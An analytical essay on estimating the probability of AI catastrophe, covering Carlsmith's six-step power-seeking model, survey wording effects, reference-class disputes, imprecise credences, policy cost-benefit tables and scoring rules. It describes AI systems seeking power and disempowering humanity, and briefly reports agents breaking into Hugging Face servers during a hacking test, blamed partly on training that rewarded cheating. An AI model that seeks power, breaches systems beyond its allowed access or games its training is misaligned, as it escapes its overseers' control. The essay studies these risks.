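People can't be expected to be fully coherent. There are too many combinations of beliefs to check, and the laws of probability also require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including the ones nobody has discovered. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, but it is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone in 1800 who gave it any chance of being prime was incoherent, though no one yet knew how to prove otherwise. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that a more realistic theory would let people doubt a logical truth until they had worked it out.

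That leaves the contradictions a person could easily have found. Three rules catch many of them, and anyone can apply the rules in a minute to numbers the person chose to state.

| Rule | A real breach | Something that only looks like a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A longer deadline cannot lower the risk | 10% by 2050, 5% by 2100 | 10% by 2050, 10.5% by 2100, from someone who expects the danger to pass |
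| One cause cannot be likelier than all causes together | 5% for extinction from AI, 3% for extinction from anything | 5% for permanent loss of control to AI, 3% for extinction from anything |
| Conditional steps must multiply to the stated total | 50% for AGI, 20% for catastrophe given AGI, 2% for catastrophe overall | The same steps with 15% overall, from someone who also fears disasters without AGI |

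The XPT medians pass the tests that apply to them, since both groups rated extinction from AI as less likely than extinction from any cause. The sceptics in Karger's later project also pass, although their estimates can look inconsistent. Their 0.1% estimate for 2100 is compatible with their 30% estimate of a bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, because the second estimate covers a much longer period and includes disasters that halve the human population as well as extinction.

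An estimate that assumes certain conditions also limits what the person's overall estimate can be. Marcus Williams's figure of 70% within three years, cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thinks there is an even chance of either happening, his overall figure must lie between 35% and 85%, depending on how likely he thinks doom would be in that case. If he then told an interviewer that his p(doom) for the next three years was 10%, it would be fair to ask him to explain.

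A critic has to compare estimates that one person held at one time, because people may change their minds, and two people can disagree without either being inconsistent. The critic also has to allow for small mismatches, since most people who say 5% would not object to 4% or 6%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate that anyone can check step by step is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided one route to disaster into six steps, all with a deadline of 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

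| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
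| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's step probabilities multiply to about 5%, which matches the total he gave. This works only because each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened. Someone who forgot this might instead multiply the six numbers in the right-hand column, which are his estimates of the chance, as of today, of getting through each step. That would give about one in 38,000, which does not reflect what he believes.

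The product is also not his p(doom). Carlsmith pointed out that it is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, because one could happen without all six steps. For example, a company might release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive, or a system without all the listed abilities might seek power anyway. He said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power. So he would not contradict himself by giving a somewhat higher figure for all AI catastrophes.

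In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. This is not incoherent either, since the laws of probability apply to the credences a person holds at the same time. But the six published numbers no longer produce his total, and he didn't say in the note which of them he changed. Small changes would have been enough. For example, the total would reach 10% if he raised 65% to 74%, 80% to 91% and 40% to 46% wherever they appear, and left the 95% alone. A reader can fairly ask which numbers he changed and why, because it would be hard to defend doubling the total without a reason for changing any of them.

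Some critics of such estimates object that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith accepted that it could affect his work in two ways. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they set the later probabilities too low. They are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the final estimate. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give the event at most 53% if they split it into six steps and 28% if they split it into twelve.

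To test for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways for things to go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admitted that this was weak protection, because he already had the six-step version in mind. He also noted that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

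People worried about AI can similarly inflate a total by listing separate routes to disaster. If someone names ten independent routes and gives each a 5% chance because that feels like the smallest reasonable number, her total is about 40%. In either case, the remedy is to check the individual estimates. A critic who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is too low or too high should say which step he misjudged, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

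### Changing the question changes the number

Coherence tests assume that a person has a number to test. A survey of the public by the XPT's organisers casts doubt on that assumption. They asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, for the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median answers were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

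The researchers then asked people from the same sample the questions in a different form. They first gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Then they asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the same group's earlier answer, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

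Facts about lightning are not evidence about AI, so the respondents can't have learned from them that extinction was less likely, but they may have learned how to use the scale. Most people rarely handle probabilities below 1%, and someone who means "very unlikely" might write 2% without realising that this is 6,000 times the chance of being killed by lightning. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled, she said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

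Another possibility is that the examples pulled the answers down. When the researchers repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have wanted the lowest answer available, which reflects an opinion about AI but isn't an estimate. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low.

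Examples can also raise an estimate. During the podcast, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to one in 70,000. He said the true figure was about one in 50,000. But she knew something about both stings and lightning, and nobody has comparable knowledge of human extinction.

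By September 2024 the institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them would probably be smaller, since superforecasters are used to small probabilities and many of the experts had thought about their numbers before. A smaller effect could still matter, because a tenfold drop would take the experts' 3% to 0.3%, below the figure that the superforecasters gave in the original format. Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who cites the public's 2% or its 1 in 30 million should mention both, whether or not they are worried about AI.

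AI researchers are also sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates seem to be in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task.

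Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible. The gap persisted in the December 2024 round, when the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio.

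*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a weakness of expert surveys. But it describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", whereas the 2023 survey asked about every task. With the review's wording, the gap would not be odd, because machines could do most jobs long before they could do all of them.

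The format of the answer made a difference too. Some respondents received a set of years and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by each, while others received probabilities and gave years. For machines that can do every task, people who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, and people who gave years put it 17 years away. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether researchers have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the answers of 49 researchers who took part in surveys in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast seemed to move from 2062 to 2076, but the change was statistically significant only among those who gave probabilities (p = 0.03), not among those who gave years (p = 0.86).

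*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 2023 survey's general question about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI produced a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the narrower event received the higher median. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in 1994. Students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Naming a particular cause seems to make it easier to imagine, and people then judge it more likely.

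The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can double from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them raise their answers.

### Contradictory people or missing credences

Grace and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so the AI Impacts results show that many respondents would have given another number if they had received another version, but not that any researcher gave contradictory answers. The public survey is stronger evidence of inconsistency because the answers came from the same sample, and nobody can coherently think that extinction has both a 5% chance and a 1 in 15 million chance.

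An interviewer could learn more by showing a respondent both her answers. If she says she meant "hardly any chance" all along and had no idea how large 2% was, she had a fairly stable opinion and expressed it badly. If she can't choose between the two numbers, she probably has no precise credence, so the inconsistency doesn't show that she misreported one. A range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence, might describe her view better. She would be irrational if she understood both numbers and insisted on keeping them, but the people who picked the lowest number on offer were probably not doing that.

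Most of the respondents had little reason to work out a number before they were asked for one, and it would be harsh to call them irrational for improvising. We can expect more of people who publish a p(doom) or want others to act on it, but even they may not have a single stable figure. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and that low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He had no exact credence, as he acknowledged, but anyone who claims that he had no credence at all would need to explain why his estimate stayed so far from both 1 in 30 million and 90%.

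## Deciding whether a probability without past cases is legitimate

Carlsmith could at least show which steps produced his 5%. Some critics think showing the steps doesn't help, because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and is unlike anything that has. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in October 2026.

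If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, any sensible person would ask for their evidence, because a probability has no authority by itself. A gambler is free to follow or ignore a tip on the Kentucky Derby, but a minister who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the people who bear the burden, and the forecaster must supply that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

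### No past cases, no theory, no authority

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. These drivers are the reference class, the past cases she considers similar enough to supply a frequency. Past tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss of a coin. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way, and extinction by AI is harder still. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

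A forecaster without past cases could still calculate a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds, after working out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can also estimate the real chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of impacts larger than any on record, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's agriculture.

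Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Carlsmith multiplied his six numbers correctly, but each of them was a judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the existential risk that passes through a particular catastrophe from the risk that doesn't. If E is the existential outcome and C the catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

This is true whatever the numbers are, so we can't use it to work them out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom) into four component probabilities and reports finding no expert estimates of any of them. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

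That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the tournament's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, for example that AI might persuade people to give it access to critical systems, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. They saw no special knowledge that would make these hunches more credible than anyone else's.

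A critic who cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to show that p(doom) is meaningless goes further than the essay does. Its argument is about governments, and it accepts that extinction forecasts may be useful to companies and interesting to academics. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on particular tests. In the preface to the reissue, they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

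### Every reference class is a choice

Philip Tetlock responds to claims that an event is unique by arguing that it can belong to many classes at once. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. A forecaster could still have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and looked up how often those happen. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this passage and accept that there is never one correct class. But they say the difference between extinction by AI and a Greek exit, though one of degree, is very large.

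The choice of reference class can greatly change the estimate. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has happened in none of n trials, its chance in the next is 1/(n + 2). No technology has yet wiped out humanity. If we count only ten technologies as transformative enough to compare with AI, the rule gives about 8%. With a hundred major inventions it gives 1%, and with ten thousand inventions of every kind, 0.01%. Nobody can say which count is right, and the resulting estimates cover much of the range in dispute. So the reference-class objection applies as much to someone who gives 0.01% because technology has never destroyed us as to someone who gives 8%.

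The worried and sceptical groups in Karger's project both argued from precedent. The worried group cited more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and the sceptics cited the slow pace at which sweeping changes usually happen. Tetlock's answer shows that both groups were entitled to look for precedents, but not that either found one close enough to base a probability on.

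A forecaster might compare theories instead of using reference classes. Suppose one theory of AI development implies a 20% chance of extinction and another implies 0.1%, and both fit everything that has happened so far equally well. That evidence can't change their relative weights, so her estimate depends on the weights she started with. Equal weights give about 10%, nine to one in favour of the second theory gives about 2%, and nine to one in favour of the first gives about 18%. Those weights depend on which theory seemed simpler or more natural to her, which is partly a matter of the concepts she is used to. By contrast, astronomers' starting views about an asteroid hardly matter, because each night's observations of its path move them all towards the same answer.

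New evidence about AI can even push people apart when they interpret it in ways that fit the views they already had. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Many people who were already worried saw systems slipping out of control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* blames training that rewarded cheating, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off.

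Still, the two theories may eventually make different predictions, and the people who hold them could agree in advance on an event that would be more likely under one than the other. Harford describes a project that might help, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. We can observe disasters of that size and survive them. But they would bring the two sides to agree only if both had accepted beforehand that a thousand deaths would make extinction more likely. Otherwise one side might say that the shock will lead people to fix the problem.

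### What refusing a number commits someone to

A decision maker who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide. A government that lets companies train ever more powerful models is doing what it would do if it thought the risk was small or the remedies useless. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could be so sure if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, since the uncertainty applies to their claim too.

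That is a good question about their policy advice, but it doesn't show that everyone who refuses to give a number secretly has one. A jury may acquit someone because the prosecution failed to prove its case, even if it doesn't think he is probably innocent. On regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. Someone can accept that rule without having an opinion about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. The rule still needs its own defence, because it settles in advance who wins when the evidence is poor.

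Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends numerical probabilities as clearer than words. Experts might say that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050, but the same words describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, which are far less likely. A space agency might act differently if the chance of a Mars landing was 5% than if it was 25%, so the experts may as well tell it which they mean. Two officials who agree that the risk from AI is "low" could likewise mean 0.1% and 5%, and discover the disagreement only when someone proposed an expensive precaution.

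Numbers don't always prevent the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Lina Khan, who considered herself an optimist at a 15% risk, and conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer blunt statements, such as the Center for AI Safety's short one on extinction risk, though they disagree with it. But Khan's number revealed the misunderstanding. If she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known she meant a 15% risk.

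A single number also leaves out how much the speaker knows. Alexander accepts this and doesn't think it is a fault. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for a mystery process whose outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails". He says the number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence it is based on can ask.

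Scott Alexander adds that someone who really knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls this idea insane. One problem is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. An even split between "doom" and "no doom" gives doom 50%, but an even split among extinction, permanent loss of control and survival in charge of our own affairs gives doom two-thirds. A person who knows nothing can't know which list to use. Alexander doesn't need this point, since he thinks we all know quite a lot, including that most technologies don't destroy the world. He calls AI probabilities "lightly held" compared with forecasts about rockets or politics, but still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

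### Showing ignorance as well as likelihood

Someone with a lightly held opinion could also give a range. A person whose imprecise credence runs from 0.1% to 20% thinks the evidence doesn't favour any number in that range enough to pick it. She can still learn from new evidence. Suppose she sees something ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. She applies the laws of probability to every number in her range, which becomes about 1% to 71%. The new range is higher but no narrower.

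The philosopher Adam Elga argued against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 10% to 80%. We offer her a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Immediately afterwards, we offer her the opposite bet, which wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees her $5. But the first bet looks bad at 80%, and the second looks bad at 10%. If she may refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, she may refuse both and miss the $5. The natural reply is that she should consider the two bets together. A government with a wide range would need to do the same with its AI policies.

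Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to separate likelihood from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on the sides we have seen, we might say the probability of a star is 1/3. Lohn instead uses two measures. Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a star, is 1/6 because we know of only one star. Plausibility is 4/6 because as many as four sides could have stars. The gap between them reflects the three sides we haven't seen.

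Lohn suggests that experts on AI risk should state three quantities that add up to one: how certain they are of catastrophe (C), how certain they are that there will be none (N), and how ignorant they are (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He then calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which is 1/3 for the die.

| Group | C | N | I | Probability, C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
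| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These figures are Lohn's illustrations, since nobody asked the groups for them. They show that two groups could find equally little evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities 250 times apart, because one of them thinks it has good evidence of safety. Judging by the reasons the groups gave, Lohn thinks they did differ about the evidence for catastrophe. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Both questions are useful to ask anyone with a p(doom), high or low.

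Lohn's mathematics is less dependable than his questions. His formula for turning evidence into a probability leaves out everything we don't know, which amounts to assuming that what we haven't seen resembles what we have. People who raise the reference-class objection dispute exactly this assumption about AI. The results also depend heavily on how an analyst combines the opinions of different experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both are otherwise undecided, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both put the rest of their confidence on all being well, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that his method, like probability, tries to "quantify the unknowable".

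### Two decisions with the same uncertain number

Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government believes the chance of human extinction from AI, if it does nothing, is between 0.1% and 20%. It counts only its own 300 million citizens and values each life at $10 million, so extinction would be a loss of $3,000 trillion. It is considering two measures.

One policy is a scheme for testing AI models and reporting accidents. It costs $2 billion, prevents $3 billion of ordinary damage, such as from hacking, and cuts the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its current level, whatever that is. The other is a long pause in developing the most powerful models, which the government would carry out with other countries. The pause costs $30 trillion in lost growth, about a year of US output, and halves the risk.

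| Chance of extinction without the measure | Net benefit of the testing scheme | Net benefit of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4 billion | −$28.5 trillion |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters' median) | $12.4 billion | −$24.3 trillion |
| 2% | $61 billion | 0 |
| 3% (XPT experts' median) | $91 billion | $15 trillion |
| 20% | $601 billion | $270 trillion |

The testing scheme is worth having at every estimate in the range, and would be worth $1 billion even if the risk were zero, so people who disagree bitterly about p(doom) can agree to it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy, which suits many possible estimates and does more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

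The pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, so the government has to ask where in the range the risk lies. A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* suggests that decision makers will want to halve the risk whatever it is, which is true when halving it is cheap. A reader of Hanania's article thought that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, and by these figures the pause is worth having at 17% and just breaks even at 2%. But at the superforecasters' 0.38%, it wastes $24 trillion.

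A government that can't narrow its range needs a rule for choosing. If it may choose any option that is best at some probability in the range, it may either pause or carry on, so the rule gives little guidance. If it chooses the option with the least bad worst case, it pauses, because at 20%, the top of its range, it expects to lose $600 trillion without a pause and $330 trillion with one. But only the top of the range matters under that rule. If someone persuaded the government to lower the top to 1%, it would carry on, because its worst-case expected losses would be $30 trillion without a pause and $45 trillion with one.

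The other figures matter as much as p(doom). If a pause drove research to less careful companies and cut the risk by only a tenth, the break-even point would rise from 2% to 10%. If a pause increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no p(doom) could justify it. But if the government also counted future generations and so valued survival a thousand times more highly, the break-even point would fall to 0.002% and the pause would be justified across the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

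The government also needs a p(doom) that estimates the chance of extinction if it does nothing. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will regulate or ban dangerous AI. Using such a forecast to argue against regulation would be a mistake.

### Holding a number and governing by it

The reference-class objection doesn't make it illegitimate for Hubinger to think there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone, or for the median superforecaster to say 0.38%. Each has to act in some way, and a number is a reasonable summary of an uncertain opinion if the person treats it as tentative and can say what would change it. Alexander compares "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real". (Bengio is another pioneer of modern AI.) From either statement, we learn that someone knowledgeable has reached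 a conclusion, and anyone who wants the reasons can read them.

A government has to do more, because it makes decisions for people who don't share its opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. Some people and companies would lose a great deal from such a rule, and they don't have to accept a researcher's 10% estimate as a reason for it. Climatologists can show the public the measurements and models behind their belief, but people who give a p(doom) can't yet do that.

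It is hard to say whether the principle applies only to restrictions. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can also ask why they should accept a risk because of someone's controversial belief that it is small. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the more alarmed forecasters, but she also told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. Anyone who agrees with her about who bears the risk and who decides has reason to demand a justification from a government that allows dangerous development as well as from one that stops it.

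A probability can be justified without a frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept cost-benefit calculations for rare disasters when the route to disaster is well understood. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they cite a 2019 report that warned a pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. They also think policymakers are spending far too little on AI risks with well-grounded causes, such as cyberattacks. Breakthrough Journal is just as hostile to p(doom) and also calls for examining the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers.

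A number on its own doesn't show what those routes are. Harford describes a large computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machines would supply it. Even if the forecast was perfect, the company couldn't have foreseen laptops from it.

So a minister could defend the testing scheme by showing that it pays for itself at any p(doom), including zero. To defend the pause, she would have to explain, in steps her opponents can examine, why the risk is probably above 2% and why a pause would reduce it. Quoting Hubinger would not be enough. A minister who rejected the pause would also owe the public an explanation, and citing the superforecasters' 0.38% would not be enough.

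## Using forecasting records to judge long-run estimates

A minister choosing between Hubinger's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% might ask whose past forecasts have been right. The main reason to give the superforecasters' extinction estimate extra weight is their record on short-run questions. How much extra weight it deserves depends on what their scores measured and whether their skill carries over to a question about the end of the century.

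### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the most widely used one in 1950. The Brier score for a forecast of probability p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different sources may not be comparable. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also 0 for a perfect forecast, and becomes more negative as the forecast gets worse.

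Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and two of the ten happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for every event | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Ben | 80% for the two that happened, 5% for the other eight | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Cara | 1% for every event | 0.20 | −0.93 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated because the events she called 20% likely happened 20% of the time. Ben's scores are far better because he could tell which two events would happen and she couldn't. Cara is badly calibrated. Her Brier score is only a little worse than Anna's, but her logarithmic score is nearly twice as bad, because logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes giving a near-zero probability to something that then happens.

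Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence. If Anna's credence in an event is 20% and she reports 20%, she should expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, where lower is better. If she reported 5%, she should expect about 0.18, and if she reported 40%, 0.20.

### Why nobody can grade a correct forecast of extinction

The XPT's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If AI killed everyone by then, someone who had said 3% would earn a logarithmic score of −3.5, much better than the −5.6 for someone who had said 0.38%, but nobody would be alive to calculate the scores. If humanity survives, the scores will be −0.030 and −0.004. The lower forecast therefore scores better in any record that people can read, however great the danger was.

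Scoring rules also stop rewarding honesty when the forecast is about human extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has a 20% chance, and someone promises her heirs a prize in 2100 that depends on her score. The prize is worthless if everyone dies, so she does best for her heirs by saying 0%, the forecast that scores highest if humanity survives.

Survival is weak evidence. If people are alive in 2036, that will favour an estimate of 0.38% for extinction by then over an estimate of 10% by only 99.6 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1. To favour the lower estimate by ten to one, we would need to see people survive on all of about 23 planets like ours.

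Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT, which began a few months later, included many short-run questions so that researchers could at least check whether people who did well on them gave different answers about extinction.

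### What the tournament's participants got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

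Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, with weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results are a reason to be modest about individual forecasters' accuracy. They don't make the no-change rule a guide to extinction risk, because that rule would correctly predict human survival every time until extinction happened.

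The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change in their own subject.

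### The four AI questions

Three of the AI questions asked how well the best systems would do on standard tests. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

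| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Someone who starts out undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, should move to 2.3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view after learning the MATH result.

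If the four outcomes were independent, an undecided reader could multiply the ratios to get about 65, which would make her more than 98% confident that the experts had the better view. But all four results probably have much the same causes, since companies were building larger models and finding better ways to train them, and two of the four tests are about mathematics. Anyone who learned in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold within three years would have expected high scores on the other tests too. In the extreme case where gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, and the ratio would be 3.7. If the four results were one surprise, they would multiply the reader's odds by between 2 and 4, making her between 67% and 80% confident in the experts' view.

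The choice between 65 and 3 matters even more for someone who began with odds of four to one in favour of the superforecasters. If she multiplied all the ratios, she would be 94% confident in the experts. If she used a factor of 3, she would be 43% confident in them and still slightly prefer the superforecasters.

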